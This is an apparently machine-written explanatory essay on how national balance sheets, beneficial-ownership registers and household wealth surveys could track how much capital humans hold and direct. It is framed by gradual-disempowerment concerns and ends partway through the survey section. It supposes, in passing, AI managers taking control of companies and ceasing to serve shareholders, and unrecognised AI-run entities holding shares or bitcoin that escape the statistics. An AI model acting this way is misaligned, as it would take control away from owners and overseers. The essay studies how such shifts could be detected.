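# Tracking how much capital humans hold with ownership registers, wealth surveys and distributional national accounts

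## Deciding what counts as human-held capital

Ownership statistics record who holds an economy's capital, meaning the land, buildings, equipment, shares and deposits that have a market value. Police use them to find out who owns or controls a shell company, while central banks and economists use them to study household debt and inequality. Now that AI systems can trade securities and manage property, researchers could also try to estimate from these records how much of an economy's capital people own and direct, and how much AI systems direct.

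Capital that humans hold is different from what economists call "human capital", which means people's skills and education. Nobody can sell a skill apart from the person who has it, and the international rules for national accounts (the bookkeeping from which countries calculate GDP) do not count human capital as an asset, as the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* points out. Capital also includes more than money. Many readers of the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* took the word to mean money alone, and a later note explains that the author was also thinking of factories and data centres. The note adds that the author worried mainly about humanity's collective position and less about the gap between rich and poor people. An estimate of human-held capital also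 concerns humanity's collective position, so if one family owned everything in a country, the estimate would still count all of that country's capital as human-held, despite the extreme inequality.

### Four relations to an asset

A person can "have" an asset in four senses. She may have legal title, the ownership that a court or a share register recognises. She may have the ultimate claim on its value, so that she gains when the price rises and keeps the proceeds of a sale. She may enjoy the income. Or she may direct the asset, deciding when to buy or sell it, how to vote if it is a share, and what to use it for. Most people never need to tell these senses apart. A family that owns the house it lives in, for example, has the house in all four.

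Legal title, ultimate ownership, income and control of a rented flat can belong to different parties. Suppose an investor bought the flat through a company to limit her liability. The company has legal title, and a land registry would list only the company. The investor has the ultimate claim because she owns all the company's shares. She has promised the rent to her retired father for life, so the income goes to him. A letting agent with a power of attorney picks the tenants, sets the rent and may sell if a good offer comes, while the tenant decides what happens in the rooms from day to day.

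Statisticians already distinguish legal from economic ownership. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), which reproduces draft chapters of the international manual, uses this distinction to tell one kind of lease from another. The economic owner is the party that takes the benefits and bears the risks. An airline that leases a plane for the plane's whole working life becomes its economic owner, though a bank keeps the title. The investor's tenant, on an ordinary lease, has neither kind of ownership.

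A pension fund spreads the four relations over many more people. The trustees, or a bank that keeps securities in custody for them, have legal title to the fund's shares. The members have the ultimate claim, which is direct where each has an individual pot and looser where the employer has promised a fixed pension and must cover any shortfall. Retired members receive the income. An asset manager chooses what to buy and sell, and often casts the votes. If the manager handed those choices to an AI system and stopped reviewing them, title, claim and income would stay where they were, and neither the share register nor the members' annual statements would change.

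The distinction between income and control also matters in proposals for sharing wealth in an economy where machines do most of the work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A citizen could draw the same income under all of them but have very different power over the machines that produce it. A universal basic income pays people cash and leaves the capital with others. A sovereign wealth fund can pay dividends to citizens, as Alaska's does, while the state acts as the shareholder. "Universal basic capital" gives people the shares, with or without votes. At the high-control end of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine equipment with a switch that lets its owner shut it down.

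### Two shares

The human-held share measures the ultimate claim, and the human-directed share measures direction. Both weight each asset by its value, so that a port counts for more than a bicycle. Let $v_i$ be the market value of asset $i$. Let $h_i$ be the fraction of that value whose ultimate claim someone can trace to natural persons, the law's term for human beings as opposed to companies. Let $d_i$ be the fraction for which people decide on purchase, sale, voting and use. Then

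$$H=\frac{\sum_i h_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D=\frac{\sum_i d_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

where $H$ is the human-held share and $D$ the human-directed share. Each piece of capital may enter the sums only once. Anyone who adds the flat to the shares of the company that owns the flat has counted one flat twice.

An invented economy with three assets shows how the shares can differ. An AI system runs 60 percent of a pension fund's portfolio. A charitable foundation, which itself has no owners, owns an office building that its human board manages.

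| Asset | Value | $h$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented flat | 300,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Pension fund's shares | 500,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Foundation's office building | 200,000 | 0 | 1 |

Here $H$ is 80 percent and $D$ is 70 percent. The remaining 20 percent in the case of $H$ is the value of a building that nobody ultimately owns. No AI system owns it either, so it would be wrong to read $1-H$ as an "AI share". Because the definition uses the word "trace", $H$ also depends on the quality of the records as well as on who owns what. If a country improves its company register, $H$ can rise even though nobody has bought or sold anything.

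Citizens own public property, such as a state railway, only through their government, and no citizen can sell her part of it. Whether such property counts as human-held depends on one's theory of the state, so it is better to list it separately and give the human-held share of capital both with and without it.

These are working definitions. No statistical office appears to publish either share, and the national accounts have no place for $D$. The United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 manual, assigns assets to "institutional units", which are people, groups of people or legal entities that can own things and make decisions for which they are legally responsible. The accounts do not record who or what makes the decisions inside a unit. AI systems, which generally cannot own property themselves, appear only as property. The Inter-secretariat Working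 Group on National Accounts recommended a separate line for them within the computer software asset class.

### Why anyone would track them

Much of the interest in such figures comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system setting out to take it. In the economic part of the argument, markets serve people because people steer the economy by what they buy, and they can buy because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. If AI systems come to do the work people do now, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and people's spending has less influence on the economy. Competition also pushes firms to let AI systems choose investments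 and suppliers, since a firm that insists on close human review may fall behind one that does not.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. In it, people keep substantial wealth, perhaps through the capital they own, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. $H$ could then stay high while $D$ fell. In the worse outcome, AI-driven activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

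$H$ itself could fall without any confiscation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a dual economy in which AI systems respect human property, both groups accumulate physical capital in parallel, and the human share gradually shrinks towards zero. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all capital and AI systems, under some future law, with 1 percent. At made-up growth rates of 5 percent a year for human holdings and 25 percent for AI holdings, people would be more than four times as rich after thirty years but would hold only about 35 percent of the total. A rising standard of living would therefore be a poor guide to the human share.

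Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they consider have no outside reference point. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. They also ask for early-warning indicators of feedback loops between the economy and politics. Their measure of corporate decisions is close to $D$, but it counts decisions, whereas $D$ weighs assets. They do not list the human-held share of capital, although one of their possible remedies is to restrict AI ownership of assets, which a regulator could hardly enforce without knowing who owns what.

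How much protection ownership gives is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it gives a lot, because people, or at least a small fraction of them, will go on owning capital by default, and capable AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, competition among easily copied workers may drive wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, likewise expect full automation to leave control with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors, an outcome that would barely change $H$.

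One objection to this is that people might own the capital and still lose their say. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on enforcement. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* describes many property rights as rows in a database run by a state or a corporation, worth only as much as the state's will and ability to enforce them. *Also very rough response*, a comment thread in which defenders of the disempowerment argument answer its critic, adds that income can flow in somebody's name while that person has little influence over it. Its example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, although the monarch no longer has much say in how it is spent.

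The critic replied in the same thread that property already depends on the state, so a shift from wages to capital income changes little. The answer was that the shift makes losing property more serious, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on ownership alone. The royal example is weaker evidence that control can slip away unnoticed, because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings gave up their powers under the threat of violence and after one of them had been beheaded.

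The two positions meet in companies that AI systems run for human owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for such companies, considers the objection that they would hasten disempowerment. It answers that AI will become increasingly important to the economy anyway, and that the returns from automating human labour have to flow somewhere. It looks to political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment. Separately, it mentions as a limitation that a human owner will not be naturally inclined to let an AI system use the company's assets for private goals that differ from her own. Anyone worried about human control would welcome that reluctance, but it has an effect only if the owner can see what the system is doing.

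So a high human-held share would be weak evidence that people remain in charge. A falling share would be more informative, even to someone who fully accepts the objection, because the optimistic case assumes that people keep their capital and a sustained fall in $H$ would undercut that assumption. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving the problem until it begins to show, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. That advice is sensible only if somebody is tracking a measure that would change as the problem emerges. $D$ would probably change sooner than $H$, but it is much harder to measure. A fall in $H$ would not always be cause for alarm, since $H$ also drops when donors endow foundations or when rich people hide their wealth behind secretive companies.

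### Three sources of data

Ownership registers grew out of the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, pressed countries to identify the people behind companies. A European Union directive of 2015 required member states to set up central registers, and the United Kingdom opened a public one in 2016. The registers are meant to let police, tax inspectors and banks find a company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it under legal tests. Each record is for a company or trust and lists one or more people connected to it. The registers do not give market values, which investigators do not need to work out whom to question.

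Central banks run the best-known wealth surveys. The Federal Reserve has conducted its Survey of Consumer Finances every three years since 1983, and the European Central Bank coordinates a similar survey with the national central banks of the euro area. Interviewers ask a sample of households what they own and owe. The banks want to know how families would cope with a fall in house prices or a rise in interest rates, and researchers use the answers to study inequality. The surveys record wealth by household, so a couple's home appears once and isn't divided between the partners.

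Distributional national accounts begin from totals for the whole economy. These totals come from national accounts, which governments developed in the middle of the twentieth century to manage their economies. National accounts follow a common manual, and the United Nations says its 2025 edition keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. They record totals for institutional sectors (households, nonprofits, corporations, government and the rest of the world), so their balance sheets show the total wealth of households but not how it is divided among them. In 2018, the economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman published a method for dividing the national income of the United States among its adults so that the parts add up to the official total. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank now divide household wealth on the same principle, but among groups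 of households instead of individual adults. All of these accounts were designed to measure inequality, and they report on groups such as the richest tenth or the bottom half, not on named people.

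## Measuring total capital with national balance sheets

Estimating either the human-held share or the human-directed share requires a figure for the total value of an economy's capital, which national balance sheets provide. Statistical offices and central banks compile them by estimating what each institutional sector owns and owes on a given date, usually the last day of a year or quarter. Unlike registers and household surveys, national balance sheets include the value of property held by every kind of owner.

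### Sorting owners into sectors

Most national accounts have followed the 2008 edition of the international manual, the System of National Accounts. *Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID.world* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2026) lists the manual's five sectors for a country's residents: non-financial corporations such as car makers, financial corporations such as banks and pension funds, general government, households, and nonprofit institutions that serve households, such as churches and charities. Everyone abroad forms a sixth sector, the rest of the world. There is no sector for unknown owners, so if statisticians fail to recognise an owner, they still have to put its assets in one of these sectors, which may have nothing to do with that owner.

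Each sector's balance sheet starts with the assets its members own directly, so a bakery company's ovens belong to the corporate sector even if one baker owns the whole company. The company's shares are an asset for the baker and a liability for the company, an amount it owes its owner. Suppose the ovens and premises are worth 300,000, the company has no other debts, and a buyer would pay 300,000 for the shares. The corporate sector then has assets and liabilities of 300,000 each, so its net worth is zero, while the baker has shares worth 300,000. The national total therefore counts the ovens and premises once, as household wealth.

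A longer chain of ownership works the same way. If the baker owns the bakery through a holding company, the holding company's shares in the bakery are its asset and its own shares are its liability. The two cancel, so the value still ends up with the baker. National accountants do not remove the shares that companies hold in each other, so the corporate sector's gross assets exceed the value of its ovens and buildings, but its net wealth is correct. The accounts therefore assign the value of corporations to households, governments, nonprofits and foreigners without tracing the ownership of any individual company.

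### A worked balance sheet

The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, publishes *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025), which contains a complete example. The example uses the sample accounts that accompany the 2008 manual, with missing detail filled in from French data for 2018. The country is imaginary and the units are arbitrary.

| Sector | Non-financial assets | Financial assets | Debts | Net wealth |
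|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,429 | 3,260 | 189 | 4,500 |
| Nonprofits | 159 | 172 | 121 | 210 |
| Government | 783 | 316 | 687 | 412 |
| Corporations, before subtracting their shares | 2,228 | 3,713 | 4,013 | 1,928 |

Non-financial assets include houses, land and machines. Financial assets are claims on somebody else, such as deposits, bonds, shares and pension rights. The net wealth of households, nonprofits and government adds up to 5,122. This sum excludes the corporations' 1,928 because the other rows already include the value of their shares. Households hold 87.9 percent of the total, nonprofits 4.1 percent and government 8.0 percent.

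Households have 88 percent of total wealth, but they own only 31 percent of the country's houses, land and machines in their own name. These assets total 4,599, of which corporations hold 48 percent, government 17 percent and nonprofits the rest. Households reach the higher share through financial assets, which make up about 70 percent of everything they own. They have 1,749 in shares and investment funds, 1,120 in deposits, bonds and similar claims, and 391 in life insurance and pension funds. So for most of their wealth, households have the ultimate claim, while a company has legal title to the underlying assets.

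The 5,122 measures what residents own, wherever it is. It leaves out the part of domestic companies that foreigners own and includes residents' holdings abroad. Foreign shareholders may well be people too, but this country's accounts record them only as the rest of the world, so a researcher would have to look for them in other countries' accounts and would miss some of them. Every claim on a foreigner is also that foreigner's liability, so the net foreign positions of all countries should add up to zero, but Chancel and colleagues report that the official figures add up to less than zero, partly because of offshore wealth.

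### Wealth that belongs to nonprofits and governments

Chancel and colleagues place nonprofits with households in a single private sector, largely because many countries do not separate the two. In the example, this would raise the human-held share by four percentage points, to 92 percent. But nonprofit wealth has no ultimate human owner, so it should stay out of that share. Where official figures combine the sectors, the guidelines recommend estimating the split, for instance from the interest, dividends and other capital income each sector receives. Statistical offices publish this income separately more often than the assets.

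Nonprofits should also have their own line because, if capital were to leave human ownership under current law, some of it could pass through entities that have no owners, such as foundations. A rise in the nonprofit share would be a reason to look more closely at who set up these nonprofits and who runs them, though large donations would also cause such a rise.

Government wealth is harder to divide among individuals, because citizens benefit from public assets through services and lower taxes. Chancel and colleagues give the example of Norway, whose residents might look artificially poor if the country's large public wealth were counted as belonging to nobody. Such wealth could be divided in proportion to the taxes people owe, or to their entitlements, such as pensions that a sovereign fund pays for. Chancel and colleagues think a special rule might be necessary for the Gulf states, where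 a smaller group controls sovereign wealth. They leave the matter to future research.

The share of capital that humans collectively hold depends on whether public wealth counts as human-held, not on how it is divided among citizens. In the example, the share is 96 percent if public wealth counts and 88 percent if it does not. The choice would matter more if AI systems took over more of a government's work and citizens had less say in how it used its assets.

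Public debt can push the household share of national wealth above 100 percent. The imaginary government owns 1,099 and owes 687, so its net wealth is 412, and households may count the government bonds they hold among their own assets. If the government had borrowed enough to bring its net wealth down to −400 while the other sectors stayed the same, the national total would fall to 4,310, and households would have 104 percent of it. That share is arithmetically correct, since part of household wealth would be claims on taxes that people have yet to pay, but it is useless as a measure of how much capital humans hold. Chancel and colleagues mention that some countries have significant negative public wealth. For those countries it is better to publish the amounts for each sector than a single percentage.

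Pensions raise a similar doubt about household wealth. Under the 2008 manual, household wealth includes unfunded pensions, which employers have promised without setting money aside. Chancel and colleagues exclude these because no assets back them and nobody can sell them. They note that 99 percent of unfunded pension entitlements in the United States in 2018 were owed to state and local government workers. Bauluz and colleagues would like to exclude unfunded pensions everywhere but have not managed it for every country. They do know that official balance sheets in France and the United Kingdom already leave them out and that the amount in Germany is very low. The human-held share should also exclude unfunded pensions, because it measures claims on assets with a market value.

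### Market value, book value and the part nobody owns

The example values corporations in two ways. Their market value is what their shares are worth, 2,752. Their book value is what they own minus their debts, 1,928. National accountants try to use current values for book value, whereas company accounts often record a building at the price the firm once paid for it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Data Tables*, the US accounts record corporate real estate at market value and equipment at replacement cost.

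With $B$ for book value and $M$ for market value, residual corporate wealth is

$$R=B-M=1{,}928-2{,}752=-824$$

Economists also express the relation as a ratio, Tobin's Q, which is $M/B$, here about 1.4. When Q is above one, $R$ is negative.

The two valuations give two definitions of national wealth. Market-value national wealth is the 5,122 from the table. Book-value national wealth adds the negative residual and comes to 4,298. It also equals the value of all the houses, land, machines and other non-financial assets in the country, 4,599, minus the 301 that residents owe foreigners on balance. The 301 comes from adding up the sectors' financial balances in the same tables. Financial claims exceed liabilities by 3,071 for households and by 51 for nonprofits, while liabilities exceed claims by 371 for government and by 3,052 for corporations when their shares count as a liability.

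The market-value definition is the right one for calculating the human-held share, because household wealth already includes shares at market prices. Dividing household wealth by the book-value total would give a share of 105 percent. Chancel and colleagues regard the two definitions as complementary, and there is an argument for book value if one cares about everyone with a stake in a company, not only its shareholders.

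Residual corporate wealth attracts attention because the accounts attribute it to no person or government. It would rise if shareholders lost control of corporate capital and share prices fell as a result. Suppose AI managers gained control of some large companies and stopped serving the shareholders. The companies would go on investing but never pay out any profits. Book value would stay at 1,928 because their factories would still be there. Investors who saw what was happening would pay less for the shares. If they marked the shares down by 200, market value would fall to 2,552 and the residual would rise from −824 to −624.

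Economists already interpret the residual in roughly this way, but with people in place of AI systems. Chancel and colleagues say Q is often below one in Germany, Japan and France, which makes the residual positive. One explanation they offer is that shareholders there have to share power with others and cannot easily liquidate a company's assets. Bauluz and colleagues mention workers and their representatives as sharing that power. So a loss of shareholder power could plausibly show in the figures.

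But they also reflect much else. A markdown of 200 is 7 percent of the shares' value in the example. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) reports that the value of shares US households held directly or through funds rose by $10.7 trillion, or 17 percent, in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because prices went up. A rise of that size in three months would hide the effect of quite a large escape.

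AI companies may push the residual the other way, making it more negative. If the books understate a company's software or research, investors still pay for them when they buy its shares. They also pay for market power, which raises expected profits without adding productive capital. A boom in AI shares could therefore lower the residual even while shareholders elsewhere in the economy were losing control of managers, human or artificial.

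Measurement also introduces errors, especially for shares that do not trade on an exchange. In preliminary notes for its release of 10 December 2026, the Federal Reserve announced that it had added certain unlisted shares with extra votes in several large public companies to its estimate of market value from 2004 onwards. This lowers the US residual for those years, although the companies themselves have not changed. The same notes describe a revision for S corporations, a US tax category for companies with a limited number of shareholders, based on tax data about their net worth. An estimate of share value based on net worth will follow book value regardless of who controls the company, so the residual will show little even if the owners have lost control.

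For many countries, the residual is estimated with a model. Bauluz and colleagues provide wealth figures for 216 countries from 1980 to 2025. Where official balance sheets are missing, they use a regression to predict corporations' non-financial assets, financial assets, debts and share value, and calculate the residual from these four numbers. This is reasonable for comparing world regions, but a regression fitted to ordinary companies cannot be used to detect an unusual kind of owner in a country with no data.

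Investors would also have to notice an escape before it could affect share prices. A company that an AI system runs competently for its shareholders does not add to the residual, nor should it, because the shareholders keep their claim. A corporation without shares would add its entire net assets to the residual, but statisticians might class it as a nonprofit and record its wealth in the nonprofit row instead. The residual is therefore an unreliable warning sign, although a sharp rise could justify examining the companies behind it if share prices, accounting methods and data sources had stayed much the same.

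### How unknown owners become American households

In the United States, an unrecognised owner is more likely to inflate measured household wealth. The Federal Reserve publishes the country's balance sheets every quarter in the *Financial Accounts*, and its *Release Highlights* describes the figures for households and nonprofits as "largely residual, derived from other sectors' data". Consumer credit is an exception and is estimated directly. For shares, the Federal Reserve starts with the total value outstanding, subtracts what pension funds, mutual funds, insurers, foreigners and other identified holders own, and assigns the rest to households.

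Suppose companies have issued shares worth 100, identified institutions hold 60, and the household estimate is the remaining 40. An AI-run entity that no source covers then buys shares worth 2 from a pension fund. The institutions now hold 58, so the household estimate rises to 42. The entity paid from a bank account that had not been identified either, so the balance had been included in household deposits. Estimated household deposits therefore fall by 2. Estimated total household wealth does not change, because the accounts have counted the entity's money as household money from the start.

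Something similar happened with hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but had no separate sector in the accounts until September 2026. Shortly before the change, the Federal Reserve explained that most assets of domestic hedge funds sat "residually on the household balance sheet". Using its old estimation method, the Federal Reserve put domestic hedge funds' total assets at about $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, including assets bought with borrowed money.

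On 11 September 2026 the Federal Reserve gave hedge funds their own sector, with figures going back to the last quarter of 2012. It did the same for several kinds of funds that lend to businesses. Households are now recorded as holding shares in the hedge funds instead of the securities inside them. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) gave figures for the first quarter of 2026 on the old basis in June, and the September release revised them, so readers can compare the two to follow the change.

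| Household sector, first quarter of 2026, trillion dollars | June | September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies, direct and through funds | 64.8 | 63.3 | −1.5 |
| Debt securities | 12.2 | 11.8 | −0.4 |
| Deposits and money market funds | 20.6 | 20.3 | −0.3 |
| Other financial assets | 10.7 | 13.1 | +2.4 |
| Net worth | 183.0 | 183.1 | +0.1 |

The June figure for other financial assets is calculated from the sector's total financial assets. FRED's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities* (2026), a series from the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts shares at 45.76 percent of that total, which implies a total of $141.6 trillion. Subtracting the items in the table, pensions of $16.7 trillion and stakes in unincorporated businesses of $16.6 trillion leaves $10.7 trillion.

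Household holdings of shares, debt securities and deposits thus fell by $2.2 trillion, a little over 2 percent. Other financial assets, which now include hedge fund shares, rose by about as much, so net worth barely changed. This pattern fits the change in method. The accounts had attributed securities owned by hedge funds to households, and after the funds got their own sector, households still had the ultimate claim on much of that wealth. The September release also added new data on pension funds and corporations, so hedge funds may not account for the whole revision.

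If the statisticians instead separated out an entity with no human owner, household net worth would fall by the entity's full value, because households would gain no fund shares to offset the loss. The hedge fund revision doesn't estimate how much such wealth exists, but it shows that the accounts can assign trillions of dollars to the wrong direct owner for years, even when the statisticians know about the error and publish a separate table on the funds. They could correct the error because hedge fund advisers must file reports once they manage at least $150 million in private funds. They could not make such a correction for an owner that files nothing.

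The household sector still includes owners other than households. The new household table in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* includes private equity funds and personal trusts, according to its notes. The combined sector also includes nonprofits. The Federal Reserve estimates households alone by subtracting what nonprofits report on their tax returns, but religious organisations and very small nonprofits do not have to file these returns, so their financial assets probably stay in the household figures. The returns also arrive late. In September 2026, the latest data on private foundations were for 2021.

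A hidden owner might be detectable only through the statistical discrepancy that the Federal Reserve publishes for each sector. This is the difference between the money the sector has available for investment, from saving and borrowing, and the money it appears to have invested. If an unrecognised entity earned income that the accounts did not count as household income, and then bought shares that they did count as household purchases, the household discrepancy would widen. Ordinary mistakes in the data on saving or lending would also widen it, and the Federal Reserve says that the overall uncertainty in its accounts cannot be quantified. A persistent discrepancy in one direction would be worth investigating, but it could not identify the cause.

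American figures also need adjusting before they can be compared with other countries' figures. The US accounts count cars, furniture and other durable goods as household wealth, whereas the international manual treats buying them as consumption. The US government's balance sheets include buildings, equipment and software but leave out land. Both choices raise households' share of total wealth. Chancel and colleagues found that few countries report the value of their mineral and energy reserves, which can be very large in developing countries and would often add to government wealth.

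### Crypto-assets, data and AI in the 2025 manual

In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, which changes what counts as capital. Data become a produced asset, like software, and statisticians will generally value them at the cost of collecting and preparing them. AI systems are still counted as computer software, but on a separate line. A crypto-asset that gives its holder a claim on an issuer is a financial asset, with a matching liability for the issuer. Bitcoin gives no such claim, so it is classified as a non-produced, non-financial asset, the same broad class as land.

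These rules will take years to appear in published figures. International bodies have aimed for most countries to switch around 2029 or 2030. The World Inequality Lab's July 2026 estimates still follow the 2008 edition. The US Federal Reserve renumbered its tables in June 2026 to match the international classification, but its household table has no line for crypto-assets.

The switch will change some measures even if ownership stays the same. Suppose corporations in the worked example turn out to have data worth 100. Their book value rises to 2,028 and the residual rises from −824 to −724, just as it would if shareholders had lost their claim to capital worth 100. Market-value national wealth does not change, because share prices already included the value of the data. Adding bitcoin would raise both national wealth and the wealth of the sectors that hold it. Anyone tracking the human-held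 share across the switch will need at least one year of figures on both the old and the new basis, as the Federal Reserve's June and September releases happened to provide for hedge funds.

Bitcoin may also be the asset statisticians are most likely to assign to the wrong sector. Its public ledger lists addresses, not names, and whoever has the secret key to an address can spend the coins there. An AI system can have such a key without opening a bank account or registering a company, and statisticians would still have to enter its coins under one of the existing sectors.

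## Measuring household holdings with wealth surveys

National balance sheets calculate much of household wealth by subtraction, so the household total can include the property of an unrecognised owner. Wealth surveys ask people directly what they own, so they can confirm that part of the household total belongs to people, although they miss a good deal of what people own.

### How the interviews work

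The two main wealth surveys are the US Survey of Consumer Finances and the euro area's Household Finance and Consumption Survey, which also covers the Czech Republic and Hungary. The US survey is the smaller one, with about 4,600 families in 2022. The Federal Reserve published the results of the latest US wave, for 2025, in October 2026. The latest European wave has almost 90,000 households in 22 countries, according to the Household Finance and Consumption Network's methodological report, *Household Finance and Consumption Survey*. The European waves have come every two to four years since 2010, and the next is for 2026.

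The latest European wave is labelled 2023, but interviewers started in the Czech Republic in February 2022 and finished in Greece in July 2025. House and share prices can change a lot in that time, so adding up the national results does not give the region's wealth on any one date.

In each European household surveyed, the interviewer looks for the "financially knowledgeable person", who answers most of the questions about money for the whole household. This person lists the household's homes, businesses, accounts and debts and puts a value on each. Someone who does not know an exact amount can give a lower and an upper limit, or else pick one of 20 preset ranges. If there is still no answer, statisticians estimate one from what other households reported. Most countries estimate each missing value five times so that researchers can see how much their results depend on these estimates.

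Every household in the data has a weight, the number of households it represents in the population. In Germany the average weight is 10,280, so one family's mistake about the value of its shares can raise or lower the estimated national total by a large sum.

### Finding enough rich households

A survey that picks households at random will produce poor estimates of total wealth, because a few households own so much of it. Suppose a town has 1,000 households. Ten of them own 20 million each and the other 990 own 200,000 each, for a total of 398 million. A survey picks 100 households at random and multiplies their combined wealth by ten. There is a 35 percent chance that it picks none of the ten rich households, in which case the estimate is 200 million. If it picks two of them, the estimate is 596 million.

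Now suppose tax records show which households are rich. The survey can then pick five of the ten, along with 95 of the others, which is called oversampling. Each rich household gets a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of about 10.4, and the estimate comes to 398 million whichever households the survey picks. In practice tax records predict wealth only roughly, so the estimate still varies, but by much less than without oversampling.

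The US survey combines a sample of addresses across the country with a list sample, drawn from tax records that suggest which families are likely to be wealthy. In Europe, 17 of the 22 countries oversample wealthy households, using whatever data their laws and registers provide. Slovakia used several clues, including large, recently built houses and streets with many high earners, and offered a commemorative coin for taking part to half of the households it had singled out.

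The table shows how well this worked in six countries. If the richest 5 percent of households were represented proportionally, they would make up 5 percent of the interviews. The last column is calculated from the oversampling rates that the Household Finance and Consumption Network publishes.

| Country | Data used to find wealthy households | Response rate, first-time households | Richest 5 percent's share of interviews |
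|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Wealth and income tax returns | 28% | 20.0% |
| France | Personal wealth data | 66% | 18.5% |
| Germany | Tax and street-level data on areas | 10% | 11.3% |
| Cyprus | Electricity consumption | 37% | 8.2% |
| Greece | Income and property values of areas | 42% | 5.2% |
| Austria | None | 38% | 3.9% |

Spain and France, which can use data on personal wealth, did far better than Greece, which had to rely on information about neighbourhoods. The last column is only a rough guide because the wealth threshold for the top 5 percent comes from the survey itself, and it is too low if the survey misses the very richest households.

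Even when statisticians know where rich people live, they often fail to get an interview. Wealthy people may have several homes and spend long periods away from the main one, and guards or gates may keep the interviewer out. They also tend to value their time highly. In the 2022 US survey, 42 percent of the households in the address sample completed an interview, down from 60 percent in 2019. The rate was 27 percent in the list sample and about 20 percent among the families likely to be wealthiest, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022*.

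A low response rate makes a survey less precise, but its estimates are still right on average if the people who refuse are like those who agree. However, the Federal Reserve found that families with higher net worth are much more likely to refuse. Its statisticians can correct for part of this because they have some information from tax records about the families that refused. In the invented town, if four of the five selected rich households refused, the fifth household's weight would rise from 2 to 10. This correction works if that household owns about as much as the four that refused own on average, which nobody can check from the survey alone.

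The human-held share therefore depends most on the least certain figures. Calculating it requires total household wealth, which is the mean multiplied by the number of households, and a few rich families can move the mean a long way. The median, the value for the family in the middle, is much steadier, but we cannot calculate a total from it. The mean and median can also move in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation between the two surveys, while mean income fell 6 percent.

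Changes in method can also look like changes in wealth. Croatia, Italy and Slovakia changed their oversampling between the 2021 and 2023 waves. If a country's survey includes more rich households than the previous wave did, measured human wealth will rise even if nobody has become richer.

### Who and what the surveys leave out

The US survey excludes the people on the Forbes 400, the magazine's annual list of the richest Americans, because they would be easy to recognise in the data. This gap is fairly simple to fill, since Forbes publishes an estimate of each person's fortune. Researchers have also used its list of the world's billionaires to judge how much wealth surveys miss at the top. Families just below the cut-off are a bigger problem, because they are eligible for the survey but often refuse to take part, and no magazine lists them all.

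Both surveys cover private households. The European one generally leaves out homeless people and residents of nursing homes, prisons, barracks, monasteries and refugee accommodation, unless they still count as members of a household elsewhere. Most of these groups probably own little, but some nursing-home residents have houses and savings, which are also human holdings.

Pensions are a larger omission. The European results count voluntary pension plans and life insurance as household wealth but exclude public and occupational pensions. The US survey counts retirement accounts that have a balance but excludes Social Security and employers' promises of a fixed pension, because their present value depends on future wages, inflation and how long people live. The human-held share should include members' claims on the shares and bonds that many occupational pension funds own for them, but not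 unfunded promises. The Household Finance and Consumption Network warns that fixed occupational pensions are a significant part of household wealth in the Netherlands, so leaving them out makes Dutch households look poorer than they are.

### Comparing survey totals with national balance sheets

Surveys usually find less household wealth than the national accounts do, and the gap is generally wider for financial assets than for real assets such as houses. To make a fair comparison, the Household Finance and Consumption Network looked only at deposits, investment funds, bonds and listed shares, which its survey and the national accounts define in much the same way. In the 2023 wave, the survey's per-person total for these assets ranged from around 30 percent of the national accounts figure in the country with the lowest coverage to over 80 percent in the country with the highest. In most countries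 the ratio had changed little or risen slightly since the previous wave.

The network adds the four kinds of asset together, so its ratios do not show whether deposits or shares are covered worse. Shares are more likely than deposits to be undercounted at the top of the wealth distribution, because rich households own most of them and are the hardest to interview. People may also have more reason to hide assets than debts.

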